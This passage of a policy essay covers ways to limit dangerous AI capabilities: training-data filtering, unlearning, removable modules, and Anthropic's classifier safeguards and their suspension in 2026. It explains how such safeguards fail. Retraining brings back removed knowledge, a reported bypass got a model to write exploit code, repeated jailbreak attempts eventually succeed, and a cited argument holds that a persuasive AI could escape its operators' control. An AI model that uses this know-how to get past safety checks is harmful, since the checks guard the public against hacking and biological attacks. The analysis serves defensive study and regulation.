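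Progress continues, though mostly on small models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) describes a method that removes more of a model's dangerous knowledge than RMU does and preserves slightly more of its general knowledge. One of the paper's two test models is Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues used more than two years earlier.

### Filtering before training

Unlearning leaves a doubt about whether the knowledge has gone or is only out of reach. Filtering avoids that doubt, provided the filter catches the right documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for dangerous biology that works in four steps:

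1. A language model extracts a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on dangerous biology.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data, which disposed of more than 90 percent of them.
3. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates whether each one really contains dangerous biology or only mentions, say, a pathogen.
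4. The developer drops the documents that the classifier flags and trains the model as usual.

Running the classifier took 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips. The computation and time required are therefore no reason for a developer to refuse to filter.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, including one on unfiltered data for comparison. For most of the training, the filtered models' data went through a cruder filter than the one described above. This filter removed every document the keyword search caught, 8.4 percent of the total. Only one filtered model had data from the full procedure, and only in a short final phase. The experiment therefore mainly tests over-filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues chose in order to miss as little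 dangerous material as possible.

The researchers first had to fix the test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original WMDP biology questions, so a model could appear to have knowledge it lacked. They removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a version that never shows the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

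The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on dangerous-biology text, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of it but still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often far fewer. The filtered models also stayed ignorant after harmless fine-tuning, such as a business might do to adapt a model to its own documents. That training quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

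O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very many. Their attack took 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect getting good data to be the main obstacle, since producing WMDP and its collections of documents cost more than $200,000.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models lacked this protection, and fine-tuning restored their average skill with viruses for less than $80. The two results may be compatible. Public databases contain most viral sequences in a form a protein model can use directly, whereas dangerous know-how in text is scattered and takes an expert to collect. The attacks also differed in size. The 305 million tokens used against O'Brien's models were about 0.06 percent of their training data, while Maiwald and colleagues used up to half a percent of the original training computation. Nobody knows whether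 a chatbot would still lack dangerous knowledge after an attack on that scale.

Filtering caused no noticeable loss in the 53 exam subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues also tested school and college biology, as knowledge worth keeping, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. RMU's collateral damage was in a subject of this kind, so the experiment doesn't establish how useful a filtered model would be to a medical student.

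O'Brien and colleagues tested a variation on filtering in which they replaced dangerous documents with plausible false ones. They expected this to make a model harder to retrain than filtering alone would. They found no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. They suspect that the false texts still taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess well.

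### When someone supplies the missing text

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each paired with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts, but did about as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering stopped the models from using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

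A capable model that never saw dangerous papers in training could still greatly help an attacker who has them but doesn't understand them. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played down this risk somewhat, reasoning that an attacker who can find the right paper can read it himself, so the model adds little. Their argument is persuasive when the model only repeats what the paper contains, but less so for the models of late 2026, which run experiments, repair their own tools and combine many documents in one task.

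Filtering dangerous text out of a model's training data protects best when that text is hard to find elsewhere. It would do more to keep people from an unpublished laboratory protocol than from a textbook chapter.

### Moonshot's filter for hacking

Frontier AI companies have published little about their own filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers had mentioned it, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

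In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as O'Brien's model. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had found hacking material in two later stages of training, some in the text the model read and some in the practice tasks it attempted during reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed it from both and kept the general programming material.

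The filter had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 percent and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filter doubled the failure rate, but the model still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures. Moonshot admits the model can still identify security flaws but says other available models do so better, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

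Either the filter missed a lot of material and a better one would do more, or most of the skill came from ordinary programming and no filter for hacking would do much. The second explanation fits the earlier evidence better, including Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview learned to write exploits. But Moonshot did remove 9.5 points, which suggests that specialised training contributes something. The result also shows that a developer can train a model to hack partly by accident, because hacking tasks end up in material collected for other purposes. A custodian with access to training records could look for such tasks.

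Moonshot said it aims not to publish a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Unlike the fixed 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biology threshold, that limit rises each time a competitor releases a model that is better at hacking.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering worked well against dangerous biology and much less well against hacking. This may be partly because, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, filtering works for precise knowledge found only in a small set of documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on any particular document. When other teams filtered toxic language out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Atil and colleagues found a similar divide in unlearning. The procedure they used for dangerous knowledge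 reduced toxic language by only 2 to 3 percent, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6 to 24 percent.

A skill such as hacking is also hard to filter out, because a model can learn it from many harmless sources. A model has to have read somewhere which strain of a virus a laboratory used in 2011, but it can learn to find memory errors from millions of ordinary bug reports. These teach it to follow a program step by step and notice where the data no longer fits the space set aside for it. A developer could remove every document containing the word "exploit" and leave the skill largely intact, and removing the bug reports as well would ruin the model for programmers.

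When Hong and colleagues gave beginners chatbots in a biology laboratory, the chatbots helped most clearly with growing cells, and no reasonable filter would remove knowledge of how to do that. The chatbots did worst on exact DNA sequences and reagents, which a filter can remove. So a filtered chatbot would lose the specific facts that someone needs for the last steps towards a weapon but keep the general teaching that gets a beginner started.

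A model that reasons well enough might also work out the missing facts from the rest of science. O'Brien's models were too weak to test this. Training one took about 2 × 10²² FLOP by the usual estimate, less than a thousandth of the figure for GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues call for experiments on larger models to see whether filtering stays effective as models improve. Until someone runs them, a custodian should retest filters with each generation of models.

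### What a custodian would have to verify

If filtering still worked on frontier models, a mandate over biological knowledge could stay very narrow. The custodian would need notice of a new open-weight model, a right to inspect it and the power to refuse publication if the filtering had failed. Once a model passed inspection, anyone could download it, and the custodian would have no reason to hold it or monitor its users. On present evidence, filtering would not allow a similarly narrow mandate for hacking or AI research.

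Someone still has to check that the developer filtered the data properly, and reading a small random sample isn't enough. Suppose a training set has 300 million documents, including all 24,453 in the WMDP biology collection. The collection would make up about one in 12,000 documents, so an inspector who read 1,000 at random would miss it entirely about nine times out of ten. The inspector would have to run a separate filter over the whole set. That would cost little compared with training, but it would require access to all of the company's training data, which companies guard as a trade secret.

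Tests of the finished model are a useful second check, but a low score can mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer. The inspector can distinguish the two by fine-tuning a copy and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. If it returns within a few hundred training steps, the developer has only hidden it. The filter has probably worked if the knowledge is still missing after ten thousand steps, at least against an attacker with similar data and equipment.

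Filtering also creates a hazard, because the removed documents form a ready-made collection of dangerous biology information. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed. A mandate that requires filtering should also require developers to destroy or secure the removed documents.

The duty to filter could itself widen the mandate. O'Brien's keyword search, which included the term "pathogen", caught 8.4 percent of documents to remove one subject. An agency that writes the keyword list for every general model decides what those models may be trained on, and it could add a topic without going back to the legislature. Signs of this would be a rising share of removed documents, or keywords unrelated to any subject listed in the law. A drafter can limit the widening by naming the subject in the law, leaving the choice of filter to the developer, and judging the result by testing the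 model.

Even a perfect filter does little if an unfiltered open-weight model of similar ability is available, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge will use that model instead. A duty to filter would therefore have to cover every developer who publishes models at that level, including those abroad, and it could not affect models people have already downloaded.

Legitimate researchers would need a way to get the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could let trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing documents, since the model can still use text it is given. A vaccine laboratory could then use the same model as everyone else, along with a licensed library of those documents. The custodian would control access to a collection of documents in a known place, a task closer to guarding a listed pathogen than to running a frontier model.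 But the custodian could restrict only material that isn't already public, and the documents in the WMDP biology collection came from published papers.

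## Building dangerous capabilities as separate modules or systems

Several research groups are trying to gather what a model learns about a dangerous subject into one detachable part. A custodian could then lock up that part, just as it could lock up a separate library of withheld documents, while everyone else uses the rest of the model. Licensed researchers could reattach the part, so nobody would have to train a second model for them.

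A more ambitious proposal would replace general models with many specialised systems, so that the custodian would hold only the dangerous ones.

### Gradient routing

During training, a program calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's prediction errors. Normally, every text changes parameters throughout the model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose which parameters a text changes based on its subject.

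Suppose a model has only two parameters, one for general use and one reserved for virology. When the model trains on a sentence about viruses, the training program calculates a change of 0.3 to the general parameter and 0.2 to the reserved one. Gradient routing multiplies the first change by 0 and the second by 1, so only the reserved parameter changes. Setting that parameter to zero after training deletes whatever training had stored in it.

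Routing is useful because labels are never complete. If a developer could label all the virology text, they could filter it out instead. Cloud and colleagues trained one model so that the word "California" affected a single chosen number in its activations. Afterwards that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words, although the researchers had not routed those words. They call this absorption. Once part of a model has begun to handle a subject, the model also uses that part for unlabelled text on the subject, which reduces the need to learn it elsewhere.

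In their first attempt to remove virology, they routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to a reserved region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region initially damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than its predictions of virology. They then repaired the model with brief training on ordinary text and tried to restore the virology with two documents. After both steps, the model's error was 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above on ordinary text.

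In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. Deleting that part removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain some biology. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds of all the biology in its training data, to catch up with an untreated model. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method, needed 13 million. Training with the reserved parts took about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability.

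*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a version with several modules, called GRAM. A large core handles general text, and four small modules hold knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch each module on or off for each customer, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. With filtering, each version would need its own training run.

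On their main measure, a score of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to remove, and filtering scored 0.85. A score of 0.60 still reflects substantial learning, but some of it is probably grammar and vocabulary that any model learns. With complete labels, removal became more effective as Roland and colleagues increased the model's size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

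Their retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. They trained the cybersecurity module on research papers and the core on ordinary program code. If hacking is mostly applied programming skill, the module would contain the literature on attacks, but much of the ability would remain in the core.

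### Cutting out experts with REX

These methods shape a model from the start of its training, so they don't work on existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes REX, which moves dangerous knowledge around inside a finished model.

REX works on mixture-of-experts models, which developers use because they save computation. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

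Suppose the router picks two experts per token. For a token in a passage about toxins, it gives a newly added expert, H, a score of 3 and two original experts, A and B, scores of 2 and 1. H and A process the token, with H weighted at e³/(e³ + e²), or 0.73, and A at 0.27. If the developer deletes H, the router picks A and B instead, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The model still produces an answer, but without anything that only H had learned.

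The procedure has four steps:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert for dangerous text and for ordinary text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Dangerous text changes only the new experts, ordinary text changes only the original ones, and the router learns to send dangerous text to the new experts.
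3. Cut out the new experts, and use RMU to clean up dangerous knowledge left in the rest of the model.
4. Put the experts back for the model's final training, then cut them out again before release.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open-weight models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 26 billion, with about 4 billion active. Intern-S2 has the same layout as the Qwen model, with 40 layers of 256 experts. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly at each stage, and the percentage for MMLU, the broad exam, before REX and after the clean-up. Random guessing scores 25 percent.

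| Model and subject | Original | Experts cut out | After clean-up | After final training | Broad exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 82.4 → 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 85.0 → 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 74.3 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, hacking | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 82.4 → 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, hacking | 58.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 85.0 → 84.1 |
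| Gemma 4, hacking | 50.8 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 74.3 → 71.9 |

Cutting out the experts removed only part of the knowledge, leaving biology scores of 63 to 70 percent. The clean-up accounted for most of the fall. When Jin and colleagues applied the clean-up alone to the original models, biology scores fell to 33 to 49 percent. Moving the knowledge first lowered the final score by another 4 to 15 points.

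The new experts do hold knowledge, though. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent. In Intern-S2, the score recovered only to 61.9 percent, well below the original 83.4. The final training raised it to 78.6 percent, and without that step licensed users would have had a damaged model.

REX did best when the models went through further training. After training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, a version of Qwen3.5 treated only with RMU improved its score on the biology questions from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, while the REX version reached 42.8 percent. But the developer had kept the new experts in place during that training, and they absorbed much of what the model learned about biology.

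People who download the public version don't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues gave the cut and cleaned models the same training without putting the experts back, biology scores rose to between 55.7 and 64.6 percent. That reversed about half to two-thirds of the removal, even though the training data excluded life-science material. A business that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could restore much of the knowledge by accident. O'Brien's filtered models still lacked the knowledge after harmless fine-tuning, so filtering still looks safer for open-weight models.

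The public version also loses legitimate knowledge. After the removal of dangerous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop in the broad exam score, though they make up only 15 percent of the questions. Removing hacking knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4 to 53.6 percent, but the final training restored most of the loss. The hacking scores measure only exam knowledge.

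Nobody has shown that any of this works at the frontier. The largest model in the gradient-routing experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues trained it only once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's open-weight model, has about 80 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training would preserve or erode the separation in GRAM. This matters for hacking because Moonshot found hacking tasks in its reinforcement learning data. Cloud and colleagues successfully used gradient routing in reinforcement learning, but with a toy program that moved around a grid of 25 squares.

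### Many specialised systems

Researchers were arguing for separate systems before language models became useful. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a kind of task, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate and another might design machine parts, and together they could eventually do anything a general system could do. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), he said that "comprehensive" has the same role in this name as "general" has in "artificial general intelligence". Such a system would produce AI agents among other things, but progress would not depend on them.

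Separate services would suit a narrow mandate, because the custodian could hold the service that designs pathogens and leave translation alone. But Drexler's collection of services grows through a service that develops new ones, which is automated AI research. That capability is already a candidate for the mandate's list, and a custodian that held it could decide which other services anyone develops with AI.

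Researchers have more recently tried to turn general models into specialised tools. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) specify what a model should keep and make it forget everything else. They have the model generate text on all sorts of subjects and train it to treat every possible next token of that text as equally likely, while also training it on medical questions. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, prompts designed to get around its refusals succeeded about 52 percent of the time before this training and under 1 percent afterwards. Its average score on four medical exams fell only from 36.7 to 36.1 percent.

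The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the method is less suited to general-purpose models, according to the paper. The method also starts from a general model, so even if a hospital could safely use a medical tool made this way, someone would still have to train and guard the general model it came from.

### Objections to specialised systems

One objection is that a task can sound narrow and still require broad understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall hearing people at AI companies suggest a system that would only talk, and would persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. They reply that to persuade wary people, the system would have to predict how each person might react and plan around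 it, and that the same abilities would also work on other problems, including escaping its operators' control.

Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge and a limited task. A translation service benefits from knowledge of medicine, law and football, but its only task is to translate. This limit holds while a developer runs the service on its own servers and controls what people can ask of it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can retrain it to use the same knowledge for something else.

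The objection is strongest for persuasion and AI research, where the evidence also suggests that the skill depends on general abilities. It is weaker for biological design, because Evo 2 can write the genome of a working virus but can't hold a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether a narrow system could save the world from other people's AI, which is more than a custodian needs. A custodian only wants useful products that aren't weapons.

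General models also sell better. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, changed little in the economy, whereas ChatGPT made people expect a big shift. They attribute the difference to ChatGPT's generality. One language model already translates, summarises and writes code, so a company that had to build and maintain a separate system for each task would be at a disadvantage, even though customers could in principle buy the specialised services as a bundle. Detachable modules avoid most of this problem because the developer still sells a general model. In experiments, they required only modest extra resources. Shilov and colleagues used a few percent more computation, and Roland and colleagues used at most 10 percent more active parameters in the affected parts of the model.

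Finally, people can recombine separate modules or systems. GRAM is designed to allow this, and its virology module works equally well with the other modules on or off. A thief who copied that module could add it to the public core, and someone with suitable data could train a replacement. Separate systems can also be used together without any theft, as when a general coding model helps a user fine-tune a biological one. Drexler himself warns in his report that AI services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents.

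Separation would still give the custodian something specific to protect. Each GRAM module in the 800-million-parameter model had about 49 million parameters, and a module would probably be useless with another company's core. But thieves can copy a file without anyone noticing, which is much harder to do with a vial of plague bacteria.

### What a custodian would have to require

Developers may not build detachable parts voluntarily. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would take significant work to put into production and would add complexity that frontier companies may prefer to avoid. A custodian that relied on such parts would have to require at least three things of developers:

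- They label enough of their training data by subject for routing to work.
- They keep the reserved part in place through all later training, since otherwise the knowledge may settle in the rest of the model.
- They submit the public version to the same retraining test as a filtered model.

The custodian would also have to decide who holds the dangerous part. A module can't run on its own, because at every layer it works on the core's activations and adds its output to the core's. To run the module, the custodian would need a copy of the whole model, which for a closed model means custody of a complete frontier system. The custodian could instead leave the module on the developer's servers and license its users, but then it would control access without holding anything. Holding the module alone makes sense mainly for open-weight models, where the custodian can download the core like anyone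 else.

None of these arrangements covers the developer's own use of the complete model before release, which matters most for automated AI research.

### When a design rule becomes control of training

GRAM and its predecessors have to be in place before training starts, when nobody knows for certain which model will turn out to be dangerous. A law that required them would therefore apply to every frontier training run and govern how developers label their data, arrange the network and update its parameters. Even if the custodian never refused a licence or held a model, its narrow mandate would have collapsed, through technical standards, into control over how every company trains its frontier models.

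A law requiring specialised systems instead of general ones would go further. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a proposal to allow AI that only writes mathematical proofs, which a simple program then checks, and to ban all other AI worldwide. They reply that any protection would come from the ban, not the proof-writing system. A rule that permits only specialised tools would likewise depend on its ban on general models, and somebody would have to find and stop every attempt to train one. Hausenloy and colleagues openly propose creating the power to do this.

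As with filtering, a drafter can avoid most of this by having the law test the finished model. The law could forbid publishing a model that regains listed knowledge within a stated amount of retraining. Developers could then choose filtering, routing, REX or a better method, and those whose models passed would not have to change how they train. Because REX works on finished models, a developer whose model failed could try to fix it without starting again, though on present evidence REX might not be enough to pass. Because the rule would not mention experts or routers, it would also still apply if model designs changed.

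Even a well-drafted rule could widen, because adding modules is easy. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 with little effect on the rest of the model. The same technique could remove knowledge of a political subject as easily as knowledge of a virus. Roland and colleagues also recommend the security principle of least privilege, under which users get only the permissions their task requires. That is sensible for knowledge about weapons, but if a custodian applied it to the whole model, users would have to justify each subject they asked about. Drafters can guard against this by allowing mandatory modules only for subjects named in the law and keeping every other subject available by default.

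## Restricting dangerous uses when a model is released

Filtering, unlearning and detachable modules all change what a model knows. A developer can instead leave that knowledge intact and control what each user can get from the model. The fourth premise of the argument for collapse is that these controls aren't enough. If that premise is false for hacking, where attempts to remove the capability have gone badly, a custodian could regulate releases without regulating training.

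Anthropic tried to restrict dangerous uses when it released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic switched off the hacking safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release of a model this capable.

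### One model, two levels of access

The first safeguard is for the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can often get around refusals, so Anthropic adds a check that works separately from the model's own answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage version of this check for hacking. First, a small program called a probe reads the model's activations in every conversation and flags suspicious ones. This takes little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. Then a safety classifier, a separate language model, reads the flagged conversations. Whether a conversation is blocked depends on the results of both the probe and the classifier.

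To train the classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about hacking and reworked them to resemble the bypasses it worried about most. It then added attacks that its automated testing systems had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

When the safeguards block a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5 made no progress with this fallback turned off and performed about as well as Opus 4.8 with it on. The public therefore got the new model for most work and Opus 4.8 for hacking, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards.

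Anthropic can switch off the safeguards for one subject at a time. Glasswing members got the model without the hacking safeguards. When Anthropic announced the two models, it also planned a programme for a small number of biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the hacking ones still on. GRAM, the experimental design with removable modules, also makes this possible, but by changing the model itself. Classifiers can do it on a finished model, so a custodian could require them without controlling how anyone trains.

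OpenAI made a similar arrangement in September 2026 for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* describes it as the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking, the level above "high" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access through a programme called Daybreak, with less restrictive safeguards. In both cases the company decides who is trustworthy, a decision that a custodian with licensing powers might want to make or at least review.

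Fable 5 also has a classifier for attempts to copy the model by training a rival on its answers, and another for work on frontier AI. The second detects requests about building the data pipelines for a large model, the infrastructure for training across many machines, or specialised chips. Anthropic says it should not affect most AI research. If so, it must allow the everyday engineering questions that both hospitals and frontier AI companies ask. This classifier also hampers Anthropic's competitors while leaving Anthropic's staff free to use the model. A custodian should therefore be cautious about copying a list of blocked subjects from a company that benefits from it.

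### What a safety margin costs

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate safety classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose users send a model 10 million requests in a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that blocks 99 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones would block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
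|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 99,999 |
| Answered | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful. The classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Suppose a stricter setting would catch the one harmful request that got through but double the false alarms, blocking another 100,000 harmless requests a day. That would be worthwhile if the harmful request would have led to an attack on a power grid, but not if it came from a teenager trying to get into a friend's account.

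Anthropic chose a very strict setting for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through, and calls this extra strictness a "safety margin". At launch, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1 percent in the example, because it includes both false alarms and correct detections, and a session can contain many requests.

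The average also hides how unevenly the restrictions affect users. A novelist may never set off a classifier, but most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 predicted how changes to the outer shell of a gene-therapy virus would affect its assembly. It beat protein models that researchers had built for such tasks, though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for this. Because the skill is also dangerous, a gene therapist who is redesigning a shell has to apply for special access or use a weaker model.

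The margin helps against deliberate bypasses, often called jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks get an answer to a request the classifier blocked only as a precaution, narrow harmful ones get one specific kind of dangerous help, and universal ones get a whole class of it. With a wide margin, an attacker who finds a small gap may get only something harmless.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the classifier, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but a developer still can't judge each request alone. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers, and looks for patterns across requests. It admits that the policy has lost it goodwill with customers. If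 a custodian made such monitoring compulsory, companies would have to store every user's conversations to find a few attackers.

The test results before release were good but incomplete. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass in a prize competition and found none. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known techniques on single requests about attacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief round of testing. The company thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible and aims instead to make bypasses slow and expensive enough to catch. A law requiring developers to show that no bypass exists would therefore probably prohibit every release.

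### From the release to the shutdown

The safeguards faced their first political test within three days. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a roughly 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary about the findings.

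The two sides disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He says the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

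On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American citizens. Its older models stayed available. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

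According to the company, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Reuters later obtained a copy, which it reported on in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In the letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That is a different concern from a customer getting around a classifier. It helps explain why the order dealt with nationality, but it doesn't explain why the order applied to British hospitals.

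On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the capability was unique to Anthropic, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested answers by 26 June.

On that date Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 came back first, even though it lacked the hacking safeguards that Fable 5 had, because the government had a list of who would be using it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so for a few days the department vetted a private company's customers.

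He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as relying on his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9 percent, a more precise figure than Anthropic's. Blocking one known technique is weak evidence of how many harmful requests of other kinds the classifier would catch.

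The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms. In the invented example, each extra tenth of a percentage point in that rate would block another 10,000 harmless requests a day. CyberScoop reports that security professionals had already complained about Fable 5 blocking routine defensive work, and ending the dispute added to their difficulties.

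Most of this account comes from Anthropic, including its most important claim, that all eight other models it tried, among them its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, the shutdown kept almost nothing from attackers. CyberScoop agrees that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. On the government's side, S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He said CAISI, another part of the department, did the assessment. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency on 12 June, but Anthropic is the source for it.

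Anthropic kept the two levels in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The new model is better at hacking, so Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, but is still more likely to block a request than the less capable Opus 5.

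### Whether using a model counts as an export

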